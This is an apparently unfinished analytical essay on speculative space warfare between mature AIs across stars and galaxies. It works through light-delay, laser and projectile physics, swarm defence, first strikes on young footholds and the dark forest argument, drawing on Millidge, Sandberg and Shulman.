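An attacker also has to wait to learn what its attack did. An attacker 10 light-years away sees the effect of a beam 20 years after firing it, and the effect of a projectile traveling at half the speed of light 30 years after launch. It can stop firing while it waits, which gives the target decades to repair the damage, or it can keep firing at things it may already have destroyed. Millidge expects an attacking galaxy to keep "firing blindly" for millions of years.

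Light delay also makes a war hard to stop. If the two systems are ten light-years apart and the target surrenders by radio on the day the first beam lands, the message takes ten years to arrive, and the last beam fired before then takes another ten years to land. The target could be under fire for 20 years after surrendering.

Old information can also be wrong about the target's capabilities. Korhonen calculates that even a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light-years apart on average, so an attacking force would arrive at least 400 years after the events its planners had seen. He worries that the target might by then be centuries ahead in technology. That wouldn't apply to two mature AIs, but the target could still have built far more defenses or sent copies of itself to other stars.

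An attacker waits much longer for reinforcements than a defender whose resources are all in one system. If an invading force ten light-years from home requests more machines, the request takes ten years to arrive and the machines take another 20 at half the speed of light. The defender can move supplies between its planets in days or months. The absolute difference is larger between galaxies, where, according to Millidge, supplies take millions of years to reach an invader but only decades or centuries to reach a defender.

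A defender spread across many stars loses part of this advantage. If its nearest other system is five light-years away, a call for help takes five years to arrive, and ships travelling at half the speed of light take ten more. Korhonen thinks allies would rarely arrive in time to stop a surprise attack, though they might still punish the attacker later. The attacker would also have years to prepare, because news of the attack would spread no faster than light.

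An attacker that times its projectiles to hit every system on the same day, to keep the targets from cooperating, gives the nearer systems more warning. Suppose the targets are ten and 15 light-years away and the projectiles travel at half the speed of light. The projectile for the farther system has to leave ten years before the other for both to arrive together. The nearer system can see that first launch ten years after it happens, which is 20 years before the impacts. An attack on the nearer system alone would have given it only ten years' warning. Beams don't have this drawback, since a beam passing through empty space is practically invisible from the side.

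Delay also limits how well machines around different stars can act together. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that lasers spread across a galaxy can't synchronise faster than light, and treats this as a major flaw in Millidge's idea of combining their beams on one target. The delay would stop the lasers from adjusting to one another during a fight, but they could follow a timetable agreed long before, which is roughly what Millidge has in mind when he requires advance notice. An attacker can use a timetable more easily than a defender because it chooses the date. Keeping the light waves themselves in step would be much harder than firing on schedule.

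An attack from far enough away gives the defender time to warn its other systems. A projectile from Andromeda at 90% of light speed could give the Milky Way up to 278,000 years of warning, about three times as long as a message needs to cross the galaxy. At 99% of light speed, the warning would be about 25,000 years, and some systems might be hit before the message reached them.

### How the balance changes with scale

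Sandberg doesn't think greater distance always makes war less likely. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Spreading out makes people safer. In his example, someone on Mars has months to move before a missile from Earth arrives. But a mature AI would have faster weapons. In six months, our gently accelerating habitat could move about 120,000 kilometres, but if Mars were 12 light-minutes away, a laser would have to allow for only about a metre of movement. Within a planetary system, distance protects against slow missiles much better than against beams.

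Sandberg is unsure about conflict between stars. Travel would be very hard at first, but a civilisation that mastered it could easily reach other systems. Across a whole galaxy, conflicts might again take too long to set up, although he stresses that this is unclear and depends partly on physics. Millidge expects the defender's advantage to grow steadily with distance. The two accounts are compatible if Millidge's is about how hard a target is to hit and Sandberg's also covers who is able to attack. The formula for aim supports Millidge on how hard targets are to hit, but it doesn't show how often rivals would be able to fight.

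Sandberg is most confident about the largest scales, where he expects peace. The expansion of the universe carries distant regions apart until not even light can pass between them, so neither can attack the other. For the same reason, he thinks even vacuum decay would be only a local problem. The Milky Way and Andromeda don't have this protection because they are moving towards each other. He expects them to meet in about five billion years.

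The table applies the two formulas to all three distances. The aim errors are for a beam aimed at a habitat in open space that accelerates at a millionth of a metre per second squared. Five million years of steady thrust would bring the habitat to about half the speed of light, so the Andromeda figure instead assumes that the habitat changes its speed by 630 metres per second, as in the ten-light-year case, and then coasts.

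| Distance | Age of the attacker's information | Aim error | Warning at 0.5c | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour | 2 hours | 26 metres | 1 hour | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Ten light-years | 20 years | 1.3 AU | 10 years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | About 10 light-years | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

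## Can an established AI be driven out of a star system?

The most detailed analysis, Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers a conflict between the Milky Way and Andromeda. It assumes the two are about equally strong and concludes that a careful defender has a large advantage. Millidge thinks this advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, but he doesn't work out that case. Rough estimates from standard physics for two stars ten light-years apart suggest that an AI could wreck its neighbour's power supply within days of the first hit, but would find it very hard to drive the neighbour out of the system altogether.

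### A war between two galaxies

The attacker's first weapon is the laser. Millidge estimates that if every star in Andromeda had a Dyson swarm, the swarms could together put 10³⁵ watts on an area a few hundred kilometres in radius. Hardly any of the light would be lost, because the space between galaxies is nearly empty. The lasers wouldn't look hostile before they were used, since a peaceful civilisation might build the same ones to send power between stars. Their weakness is that the attacker has to aim them using old information about the target.

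A careful defender would therefore keep nothing important in a predictable place. Millidge suggests lifting the hydrogen out of the stars and giving it to billions of mobile habitats, which would fuse it for power and change their orbits at random every few thousand years. The defender would leave only expendable things near a star. If it knew where the beams would come from, it could also shelter some equipment behind a large black hole.

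Relativistic projectiles can steer, so the attacker would use them against the habitats. They take more energy than beams, the attacker never gets their mass back, and the defender has time to react. Millidge's defender has telescopes and outposts far outside its galaxy, and lasers that can track hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second. The defender only has to blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, and it will almost certainly miss everything. In his talk on the essay, Wiblin said the core of the defender's advantage is that deflecting a projectile takes fewer resources than launching one.

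Invading probes that brake with rockets have to carry their braking fuel. Their exhaust points toward the defender while they brake, which takes thousands of years for a large fleet and makes surprise difficult. The probes are also more delicate than projectiles, and after landing they have to build an industry where the defender has had millions of years to take the best resources. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker therefore sends them last, to settle in the wreckage and build beam weapons inside the defender's galaxy.

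The defender also keeps reserves, including factories that stay cold and dark on obscure orbits, spare copies of its minds, and weapons for hitting back.

Millidge thinks an attacker would almost never wipe out a defender that had prepared like this. The war could last for millions or even billions of years, and the attacker would lose more than it could gain, so he expects whoever fills a galaxy first to keep it. He writes that offense and defense are "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring solar systems, where defense keeps only a small advantage. Beams are easier to aim over these shorter distances, and projectiles may be harder to distinguish from other objects moving within a galaxy.

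### Beams at ten light-years

A laser beam spreads as it travels. The radius of the spot it makes is about

r = 1.22 · λL/D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the emitter, also called the aperture. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, a spot 300 kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance needs an aperture of about 96 million kilometres. That is 0.6 AU, where 1 AU is the distance from the Sun to Earth. Millidge's "thousands of kilometers" is therefore far too small. An aperture of 5,000 kilometres would make a spot about eight times as wide as the Sun.

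This mistake doesn't save the target. Even in a spot that wide, an Earth-sized planet would take about a quarter of an hour to absorb 10³² joules, the energy Millidge says is needed to blow Earth apart. A galaxy-scale civilisation could probably build the larger aperture anyway, since elsewhere in the essay he gives it telescope arrays 100 AU across. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, by the anonymous writer sgeos (2026), concludes that beams spread too much to be effective between galaxies, but its beam widths are a thousand times too large. Correcting them makes the beams a million times as intense.

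Millidge also says that 10³⁵ watts would vaporise Earth in ten microseconds. Vaporising Earth takes about 10³² joules, which 10³⁵ watts would deliver in a millisecond, though the difference has little practical effect. Wiblin repeats the error, saying "a few microseconds" just after giving the thousand-to-one ratio that implies a millisecond.

An attacker ten light-years away can focus a beam onto a 300-kilometre spot with an aperture only about 400 kilometres wide. Heat is the harder problem, because the beam would be about as intense at a 400-kilometre emitter as at the target. To damage the target without damaging itself, the attacker needs a much wider emitter. If the emitters can withstand a million watts per square metre, about 700 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth, then sending the Sun's whole output takes a disc of them 0.15 AU across. A Dyson swarm has more than enough room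 for that disc, but the beam will focus only if the emitters can keep their light waves in step.

An attacker with the output of one star has far less power than Millidge's galaxy, whose 10³⁵ watts equal the output of about 260 million Suns. With the Sun's entire output, an attacker would need three days to deliver 10³² joules, and longer in practice because no laser is perfectly efficient.

A widened beam would do little damage to a neighbour's swarm, just as it does little to dodging habitats. Spread over a disc 1 AU in radius, the Sun's entire output would be only four times as intense as sunlight at Earth. A thin collector already facing its own star would heat up from about 60°C to about 220°C, which might ruin delicate electronics but wouldn't melt metal.

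A narrow beam swept across the disc could destroy the swarm outright. A swarm made from Mercury and spread over a sphere 1 AU in radius would have about 1.2 kilograms of collector per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of steel 0.15 millimetres thick. Boiling all of it away takes about 2.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or two hours of the Sun's output. Lifting Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, so boiling the swarm away takes roughly as much energy as lifting its material off the planet. An attacker with the Sun's full output would need eight days if only 1% of its power ended up as heat in the collectors.

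With about a dozen stars, the attacker could burn the whole swarm in ten minutes, before news of the attack could cross it, which takes up to 17 minutes. But one star is enough if the swarm has no defense. Even if the survivors rebuilt the swarm every three decades, burning it again would take only a few days of the attacker's output each time.

The same arithmetic supports Millidge's advice for galaxies. With 10³⁵ watts, an attacker could burn the swarms around 100 billion stars in about a month, if it could predict each star's position to within 1 AU after five million years. A galaxy-scale defender can give up its swarms and scatter, but a star-scale defender may have no other source of power.

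### Shooting down projectiles

According to sgeos, a kilogram moving at 90% of light speed carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, the equivalent of 28 megatons of TNT. A one-tonne projectile therefore takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules to launch. The Sun gives off enough energy every second for three million such launches.

Stopping a projectile can take much less energy than launching it. Ten billion joules would boil away a tonne of steel, so if every joule landed on target, a defender could destroy a one-tonne projectile with a ten-billionth of the energy the attacker used to launch it. Blinding the projectile's sensors would presumably take only a small part of those ten billion joules. Centauri Dreams' *Lasers* (2012) reports small-scale laboratory tests of the basic method, for lasers meant to push asteroids off course by boiling their surfaces. The escaping gas contaminated the laser less than expected,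 and Massimiliano Vasile, who led the work, preferred a flotilla of small craft to a single large one.

But a projectile can dodge as well. Suppose a defender with a laser beside the target first sees the projectile when it is one light-hour away, 400 seconds before impact. A beam fired immediately takes 190 seconds to reach the projectile, which leaves 210 seconds for the projectile to drift off course. When the beam arrives, the observation used to aim it is 63 minutes old. If the projectile has accelerated sideways throughout that time at one metre per second squared, a tenth of Earth's gravity, it could be anywhere in a disc 1,400 kilometres in radius, and the beam has to cover the whole disc. The table repeats the calculation for a projectile with a square metre of frontal area, allowing for the slower passage of time on board.

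| Where the defender sees it | Time left until impact | Radius the beam must cover | Energy to boil it, compared with the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 400 seconds | 1,400 km | 500 times as much |
| 13 light-minutes | 87 seconds | 64 km | About the same |
| 1 light-minute | 6.7 seconds | 380 metres | 26,000 times less |

A laser beside the target saves an enormous amount of energy by waiting until the projectile is close, as Millidge expects. By then, he notes, the region the projectile could be in is quite small.

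A boiled projectile becomes a cloud of gas that keeps its energy and still moves at 90% of light speed. In the last row of the table, the beam arrives 3.5 seconds before impact. If the gas spreads at two kilometres per second, the cloud has a radius of only seven kilometres when it reaches the target. Each square metre then receives enough energy to boil through about 11 metres of steel, which would destroy a habitat.

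The defender therefore needs lasers far out along the projectile's path. A station one light-hour in front of the target can fire at close range, when dodging hardly helps, and the gas then has 4,000 seconds to spread. The cloud would be 8,000 kilometres in radius on arrival and would bring each square metre about as much energy as seven minutes of sunlight at Earth. That energy would arrive as penetrating radiation, which could kill a person or damage unshielded electronics but wouldn't destroy the habitat. If pushing a blinded projectile ten kilometres off course were enough, the station would only need to give it a sideways speed of 2.5 metres per second.

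The defender needs about 250,000 stations to have one within a light-second of every path from a single neighbouring star system to a swarm 1 AU in radius. That is a small number for an AI that has taken apart a planet. Each station would have only a second or two to notice the projectile, aim and fire, so the defender would probably want several layers.

### Swarms, dust and stealth

The comparison of energies assumes that the defender has enough lasers. If the attacker used 1% of the Sun's output for one year, it could launch a trillion one-tonne projectiles, together no heavier than an asteroid nine kilometres across. It could launch the slower ones first so that they all arrived together. Boiling a trillion projectiles at close range would still take less than a ten-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output, but 250,000 stations would each have to hit four million projectiles in a second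 or two.

If one station could stop a thousand projectiles, the defender would need a billion stations to stop a trillion. At a thousand tonnes each, the stations would have as much mass as the projectiles. The two sides are therefore much more evenly matched in mass than in energy, which fits Millidge's view that the contest between stars is finely balanced. The defender can reuse its stations, but the attacker can choose when to fire and can aim some of its projectiles at the stations.

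Millidge expects attackers to split each projectile into many small ones near its target. Even a one-gram fragment at 90% of light speed carries as much energy as 28 kilotons of TNT. Fragments this small probably couldn't steer, so releasing them earlier gives the target more time to move out of their way. A habitat that accelerates at a millionth of a metre per second squared can move almost five kilometres before fragments released a light-day away arrive, but only eight metres if they are released a light-hour away. Releasing them later, however, gives the stations a better chance of hitting the projectile before it splits.

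Dust may be a better defence against large numbers of incoming objects. Millidge suggests spreading thin "minefields" of it along likely routes, since an object at these speeds hits a stationary grain with as much energy as if the grain were the one moving. In a later essay on settling other galaxies, *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Millidge says that hitting a clump of about a gram would be catastrophic even for a heavily shielded probe. Putting a one-gram grain in front of every square metre of a swarm 1 AU in radius would take about a thirteenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. But the grains would orbit the star, so they wouldn't stay between the swarm and a particular neighbour. A complete shell one light-hour out would cover every direction and need about a fifth of the Moon's mass. The defender wouldn't have to aim at anything, but it would have to keep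 replacing grains and leave itself a way through.

The attacker's other option is to hide its projectiles. Millidge proposes making them very cold and dark, using only passive sensors, and radiating any heat in a narrow beam away from the target. This is much harder between stars than between galaxies because the gas is denser and heats the projectile more. By sgeos's figures, space inside a galaxy has about one particle per cubic centimetre, ten million times as many as the space between galaxies. At 90% of light speed, this gas would heat the front of the projectile with about 120 kilowatts per square metre, compared with about a hundredth of a watt between galaxies. Some regions near the Sun are perhaps ten times emptier than sgeos's average, but a projectile there would still be warm.

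If that heat escaped in all directions, a telescope with 100 square kilometres of mirror could collect about a dozen photons a second from a projectile one light-year away. Those photons would arrive 41 days before impact, and the defender would still have to pick them out from the other light in the sky. If the attacker managed to send all the heat backwards, the projectile would be much harder to see.

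The launcher is also difficult to hide. In the later essay, Millidge describes a chain of magnetic stations, up to hundreds of AU long, that would accelerate a delicate probe at hundreds of times Earth's gravity until it reached 90% of light speed. A solid slug could tolerate greater acceleration, but even at a million times Earth's gravity it would need a track 12 million kilometres long, about 30 times the distance to the Moon. A neighbour ten light-years away could see such a track and tell which way it pointed, but not whether its owner meant to launch settlers or weapons.

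On balance, the deflection argument still applies between stars, but it is weaker than it is between galaxies. A defender can't rely on it without stations far from home. If it has spent decades building them and has filled the approaches with dust, it could probably stop a few projectiles using very few resources, and a large number using about as many resources as the attacker.

### Landing and staying

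An attacker that destroys the swarm still has to land something to take the star. Millidge's first argument against invaders is that they need a lot of fuel to stop. The argument is strong between galaxies, because a slow trip across 2.5 million light-years would take too long. At ten light-years, a patient AI can send slower probes, which need less fuel to stop. The table uses the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

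| Speed | Travel time over ten light-years | Mass before braking, per tonne landed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 100 years | 3.3 tonnes |
| 20% | 50 years | 11 tonnes |
| 50% | 20 years | About 680 tonnes |
| 90% | 11 years | About 40 million tonnes |

Wiblin says slowing down takes "basically the same amount again" of equipment as speeding up. This estimate is far too low for a fusion rocket at the speeds he discusses, but fairly close for one at a tenth of light speed.

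Magnetic sails weaken the fuel argument further, and they should work much better between stars than between galaxies because there is more gas to brake against. Millidge replies that the drag heats the gas, which then glows in every direction, so the invader is still detectable.

The heavier a probe is, the more brightly it glows as it slows down. A tonne moving at a tenth of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. If it sheds that energy over one year, it gives off an average of 14 gigawatts, which a nearby AI could hardly miss. A 30-gram self-replicating probe would give off about 430 kilowatts, or nine kilowatts if it took 50 years to slow down, about as much as three electric kettles. It's doubtful that anyone could make a magnetic sail light enough for a 30-gram probe, but a probe that small would clearly be much harder to see than an invasion fleet.

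The defences at the destination are a more serious obstacle. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman whether offense or defense would have the advantage in space. Shulman's first points favoured the defender. A probe moving at a large fraction of light speed can hit a grain of dust and explode, and an attacker can't send as much military material to another star as the defender can already have there. The energy needed to send probes supports his second point. An attacker that used the Sun's entire output for a year to send probes at a tenth of light speed could land about 8 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. That is a 40,000th of the mass of Mercury, so the attacker would need 40,000 years to match a swarm with Mercury's mass.

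Self-replicating probes get around this by growing after they land, but the defender controls the places where growth is fastest. At the far edge of the comet cloud, sunlight is less than a ten-billionth as strong as it is at Earth. A replicator hiding there would have to run on fusion, or wait. If it moved towards the star, it would come within range of lasers powered by the star's whole output.

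An attacker would therefore want its probes to arrive soon after its beam burns the swarm. A probe that travels at a tenth of light speed would have to leave 90 years before the beam. When it lands, the defender may have lost nearly all its power, and both sides could be racing to build up from very little. If the invader won, it would also have solved the attacker's aiming problem, because beams fired from inside the system only have to allow for delays of minutes or hours.

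The defender's reserves would probably decide the race. Growth at the rate Armstrong and Sandberg calculate means doubling about every seven months. A defender whose hidden factories were a thousand times larger than the invader's first one would be nearly six years ahead, and could use that lead to build weapons and hunt the invader down. The attacker could try to erase the lead with a second round of beams, but it would be aiming at survivors it hadn't seen since before the war.

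Even if the invader won, it might not get rid of the defender. The comet cloud is far too large to sweep with a beam, so neither side could be sure that the other had no machines left on distant comets. An established AI could lose control of its star and hide in the system for a very long time.

### Soft targets

In the discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether good values can survive competition with ruthless ones, one commenter put the chance that space favours defense at roughly 80%, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them from others with little effort. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so a small share of the resources would be enough for an adequate defense. The commenter didn't distinguish between stars and galaxies, and the estimate isn't based on a calculation.

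The same exchange produced what may be the best objection, that the most efficient megastructures could be easy targets because they can't move unpredictably fast enough. If so, defense has a hidden drawback, since the owner has to give up its best power plants to be safe. The beam calculation supports this objection between neighbouring stars. A Dyson swarm near its star is the most efficient way to collect the star's energy, and one neighbour could burn it in days.

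Thin collectors can protect themselves by turning edge-on to a dangerous neighbour. If each one always keeps its edge towards that neighbour, and otherwise faces its own star as well as it can, the swarm loses only about 21% of its power. If the collectors are aligned to within a thousandth of a radian (about three arcminutes), a beam has to deliver a thousand times as much energy to boil them, or 12 weeks of the Sun's output instead of two hours. With two dangerous neighbours in different directions, the swarm loses half its power, and with three there is generally no safe angle. Turning edge-on also doesn't protect habitats and factories, which are thick from every side.

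Moving the swarm outward takes too much material for the protection it gives. At 30 AU, roughly Neptune's distance, the swarm needs 900 times the area to catch the same light. Collectors of the same thickness would take 900 times the mass of Mercury, and the Sun's four rocky planets together have only about 36 times Mercury's mass. The attacker would then need 11 weeks of output instead of two hours, about the same gain as turning the collectors edge-on.

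Millidge's own solution is for the AI to stop depending on its star. Jupiter contains enough hydrogen to match the Sun's power output for about 70 million years, and habitats could carry that hydrogen anywhere. This plan requires a mature AI to be able to fuse ordinary hydrogen in a reactor. Millidge assumes it can, but Shulman says that fusing hydrogen outside a star is exceedingly hard. If that remains true even with mature technology, a star-scale AI can't scatter without giving up most of its power, and the soft-target objection is very strong at this distance.

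Scattering an AI across a star system also slows its thinking. Millidge notes that the most powerful minds would be dense, so that their parts could communicate quickly, and that dense minds make good targets. A signal takes 17 minutes to cross a swarm 1 AU in radius, and can take more than three years to travel between habitats on opposite sides of the comet cloud. An AI spread that widely would behave more like a group of separate AIs.

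Given these resource requirements, the 80% figure looks too high for neighbouring stars if the defender has to protect a swarm close to its star, because wrecking a swarm takes few resources. The figure is more plausible for conquest, since an attacker has to brake, land and outgrow whatever has survived. It may even be too low between galaxies, where a defender has more places to scatter and the attacker's information is far older.

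### Whether the star is worth the cost

An attack can be very inefficient and still gain the attacker more energy than it uses. Shulman points out that a star holds a huge amount of energy but releases it over billions of years. In his example, an attacker uses a thousand years of a star's output to capture another star, then keeps it for a billion years and gets back a million times the energy it used. A large empire surrounding a small civilisation could bear the losses even more easily.

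As with any very patient attacker, a favourable cost ratio would not be enough to make the war unprofitable.

However, Shulman thinks a scorched-earth strategy would favour defense if the defender could use up the star quickly, for example by putting it into a black hole and extracting most of the usable energy. The defender could then use that energy for weapons and leave the attacker with very little. He declines to say whether stars and galaxies are, all things considered, too well protected to be worth attacking.

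A galaxy-scale civilisation might have black holes and millions of years in which to destroy its resources before an attacker could take them. An AI with a single star would struggle to do this fast enough. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity takes as much energy as the Sun emits in roughly 30 million years, and an attacker from ten light-years away could arrive within a century. Unless the defender had a black hole nearby or some faster way to burn hydrogen, nearly all of the star's energy would be left for the winner.

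## First strikes against young or unsuspecting rivals

An AI that has held a star system for centuries can have hidden factories, stations far out along the approaches and the star's whole output, while a foothold (a newly arrived probe and its first industry) has none of these. The anonymous critique *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that Millidge assumes equal rivals when unequal ones are the normal case. A new settlement beside an old one is an extreme example of such inequality.

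### How long a foothold stays weak

Suppose a probe lands a one-tonne seed factory on an asteroid, and its industry doubles in mass every year. To reach 10²⁰ kilograms, about a ninth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, it has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁷. That takes

log₂(10¹⁷) ≈ 56 doublings

or 56 years. It weighs about a thousand tonnes after ten years and a million tonnes after 20. Even ten years before the end, it has only a thousandth of its final mass.

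Nobody knows what the doubling time would be. The seven-month doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures would shorten the 56 years to 33. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about who might come to control space, calculated that a million-tonne colony doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. The commenter ignored waste heat, which might be the real limit.

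The post argues that the first AI to reach a system would probably have no more than a few years' lead over the second. It estimates that fighting would heavily favour the attacker for perhaps 20 years, until the first AI has a primitive Dyson swarm. After that, an attacker would need about 5 times the defender's resources, and possibly as much as 20 times. These estimates are one person's judgements, not calculations. If a primitive swarm means a thousandth of one made from Mercury, a one-tonne seed would need 58 doublings to build it. Finishing in 20 years would require a doubling every four months. At one doubling a year, the AI would be weak for 58 years.

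### Arriving second

Suppose a rival lands an equal seed in the same system five years later. The first AI's industry has doubled five times by then, so it has 32 times the rival's mass. If both keep doubling every year, the ratio stays at 32 to 1 until the material runs out, and the first AI ends up with 97% of it. To match the first AI on arrival, the rival would have to land 32 tonnes, or about a thousand tonnes if it came ten years late.

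The forum post applies the same reasoning to a race to build a swarm around the Sun. Its author estimates that after four years of growth the leader's collectors cover 80 times their original area. By then, matching an initial investment of $500 million would take $40 billion.

A lead of 32 to 1 doesn't guarantee control of the system, though. When the rival lands, the first AI has only 32 tonnes of machinery to search for a one-tonne factory, and a system like ours has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre wide. Twenty years later, the first AI has enough industry to put a station of about 30 tonnes on each of a million asteroids, but by then the rival has a million tonnes and may be able to fight back.

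The latecomer can also win by growing faster. If its industry doubles every 10 months instead of every 12, it catches up 25 years after landing, when each side has about a billion tonnes. Two mature AIs have the same technology, so its faster growth would have to come from an advantage such as a site closer to the star.

Guarding against all this slows the leader down. If it spends half its output on defense from the day it lands, its industry doubles every two years instead of every year. A rival that arrives five years later and spends nothing on defense then catches up in another five. Only the leader would have a stock of weapons by then, so the rival is gambling that the leader can't find it.

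### A strike from the next star

An established neighbour is a greater danger than another probe because it can draw on a whole star's output. If the neighbour is ten light-years away, its first beam can't reach the foothold until 20 years after the landing. The table shows the state of the foothold when the beam arrives.

| Doubling time | Time from one tonne to 10²⁰ kg | Industry when the first beam could arrive |
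|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.7 years | Already past 10²⁰ kg |
| Seven months | 33 years | 21 billion tonnes |
| One year | 56 years | One million tonnes |
| Two years | 113 years | One thousand tonnes |

A foothold that doubles every four months or faster will be too large to stop by the time the first response arrives from a rival ten light-years away. If the hostile neighbour were as close as Proxima Centauri is to the Sun, the foothold would have to double about every eight weeks.

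To strike first, the neighbour also has to notice the young rival. A thousand tonnes of thin collectors would give off about as much heat as the kilometre-wide asteroid they were made from. Ten light-years away, even a telescope with 100 square kilometres of mirror would receive at most a few dozen photons of that heat a second, mixed with the light of the star and all its other asteroids. The neighbour is more likely to notice the seed arriving, because a one-tonne seed that takes a year to brake from a tenth of light speed gives off more than ten times as much heat as the collectors.

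The neighbour could also react to the launch. Suppose the seed travels at half the speed of light from a third star, and all three stars are ten light-years apart. The neighbour sees the launch in year 10. If it fires at the destination immediately, its beam arrives in year 20, as the seed lands.

The neighbour wouldn't know which asteroid to aim at, but it could sweep a whole disc 3 AU in radius. Delivering enough energy to boil a centimetre and a half of steel everywhere in the disc would take 19 days of the Sun's output, if the lasers wasted nothing. This would destroy a factory's solar collectors, though not a factory under several metres of rock. By sweeping the disc once a year, the neighbour could keep any solar-powered foothold from growing much, using about 5% of its output. A buried factory that ran on fusion could keep growing.

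A civilisation colonising a galaxy may also be vulnerable before it finishes. A response from Andromeda would take at least five million years to arrive, and estimates of how long probes would need to fill the Milky Way range from 4 million to 300 million years, so a slow coloniser might be attacked partway through. Wiblin thinks an attacker could seriously damage an early or naive civilisation that had clustered everything around predictable points, and Millidge expects such an attack to take far fewer resources than one on a mature galaxy.

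### The dark forest argument

Some people think every civilization would attack others as early as possible. The novelist Liu Cixin gave this view its name in *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest of armed hunters who keep quiet and shoot whoever they find. Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski had made much the same case in *The Killing Star* (1995), a novel in which aliens bombard humanity with relativistic projectiles. The novel's argument is that every species will put its own survival first, that passive species don't come to dominate their worlds, and that each species will expect the others to think the same way.

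New Space Economy (2025) describes Liu's version as two axioms joined by a "chain of suspicion" and a "technological explosion". With the assumption about weapons that the conclusion also needs, the premises are:

1. Survival comes before everything else.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but matter is finite.
3. Nobody can know a distant civilisation's intentions, or what it believes about theirs.
4. A weak civilisation's technology can leap ahead while messages and weapons are in transit.
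5. An attack is cheap, and the victim can't tell where it came from.

If all five are true, the safest course is to hide and to destroy any neighbour on sight.

But putting survival first doesn't automatically favour attacking. Let p be the chance that a neighbour will destroy you if you leave it alone, and q the chance that, if you attack, somebody destroys you in return. Attacking makes you safer only if

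q < p

so the argument needs p to be fairly large and q to be very small.

Suspicion can make p larger. An AI that questions a neighbour ten light-years away must wait 20 years for an answer, which may be a lie. Even a peaceful AI could attack because it thought its neighbour was about to. This can happen when attack has no real advantage, as long as both sides believe it does. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that states are already making this mistake in Earth orbit, and that they worsen the security dilemma by exaggerating the advantage of attack and ruling out ways to reassure each other. Still, an AI that doesn't know its neighbour's intentions can't conclude from that alone that p is 50% rather than one in a million.

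The premise about technology doesn't apply to mature AIs, because they have nothing important left to invent, but industrial growth can take its place in the argument. Suppose a foothold doubles in size every year, and an attacker ten light-years away sees a thousand tonnes of industry there. The attacker is seeing the foothold as it was ten years ago. If it fires immediately, the foothold will have grown to a billion tonnes by the time a beam arrives, or a trillion tonnes by the time a projectile travelling at half the speed of light does. An AI might fear what a small neighbour could become by the time it was able to react.

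### Can one strike finish the job?

In Liu's novel, one small object moving at nearly light speed makes a star explode. Known physics doesn't allow that. A one-tonne projectile at 99% of light speed carries about as much energy as the Sun emits in a millionth of a second, and pulling the Sun apart would take about as much as it emits in 30 million years.

The attacker therefore has to destroy every machine, one by one. The personal essay *dark forest is dumb* points out that a single self-sustaining group of survivors can eventually rebuild, and the attacker can't verify whether it has left one. Suppose a strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of the target's holdings, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 90% if there are ten, 37% if there are 100 and 0.004% if there are 1,000. An unsuspecting AI may keep everything in a single swarm, but one that suspects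 it has neighbours can hide many replicators with little material, since a thousand at 30 grams each would weigh 30 kilograms.

Destroying a foothold doesn't solve this problem either. It can win territory, but the AI that sent the foothold still has its home system and can use that star's whole output to retaliate. Only a rival that exists in a single place is vulnerable to the kind of first strike described in the dark forest argument.

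The distance between civilisations also matters. The same essay argues that below a certain density of civilisations, each can expand without worry. Korhonen's million civilisations would be about 200 light-years apart, so 400 years would pass between a civilisation's first visible growth and the first beam from a neighbour. If it spread at an average of a tenth of light speed, it would by then have reached the hundreds of star systems within 40 light-years. If the neighbours were ten light-years apart, the beam would arrive after 20 years, before the target could reach even the nearest star at that speed.

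Hiding from the neighbours is also difficult. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* notes that human radio signals were leaking into space long before anyone searched systematically for aliens. A Dyson swarm would be much more conspicuous, because it would have to radiate the starlight it absorbs as heat. The premise that civilisations keep growing therefore conflicts with the conclusion that they hide. *dark forest is dumb* adds that if attacks worked well enough to wipe out every neighbour, one civilisation could clear the region around it and expand in the open.

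### Who fired?

A fast attack is hard to keep anonymous. A laser beam arrives from the direction of the attacker's star and burns only the side of each object that faces the beam. The path of a projectile that flies straight also points back to its origin, and the launcher may be visible for years beforehand.

*Colder Wars* proposes a slower method that hides the attacker better. The attacker sneaks into the victim's outer system and sends comets or asteroids inward, so an investigation finds only local rock. Alternatively, it steals an asteroid from another system and throws it at the victim, who then retaliates against the wrong neighbour.

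A comet strike could work against a civilisation that lives on a planet. A comet of Halley's mass falling from the outer system would hit Earth with the energy of about 50 million megatons of TNT. Against a swarm, the same comet would make a hole about ten kilometres across. Without a push, it would take about 45 years to fall from 40 AU, so a mature AI would have plenty of time to detect and deflect it. An attacker can strike anonymously or quickly, but doing both looks very hard.

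A complete swarm hides its star's visible light, so if a beam burned the swarm away, third parties in neighbouring systems would see the star reappear. They would know that something had destroyed the swarm, but not who had done it unless a survivor told them. They would then have good reason to fear the attacker. Wiblin suggests that a war between galaxies might bring in outsiders because the whole observable universe could watch it.

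### How far nuclear deterrence carries over

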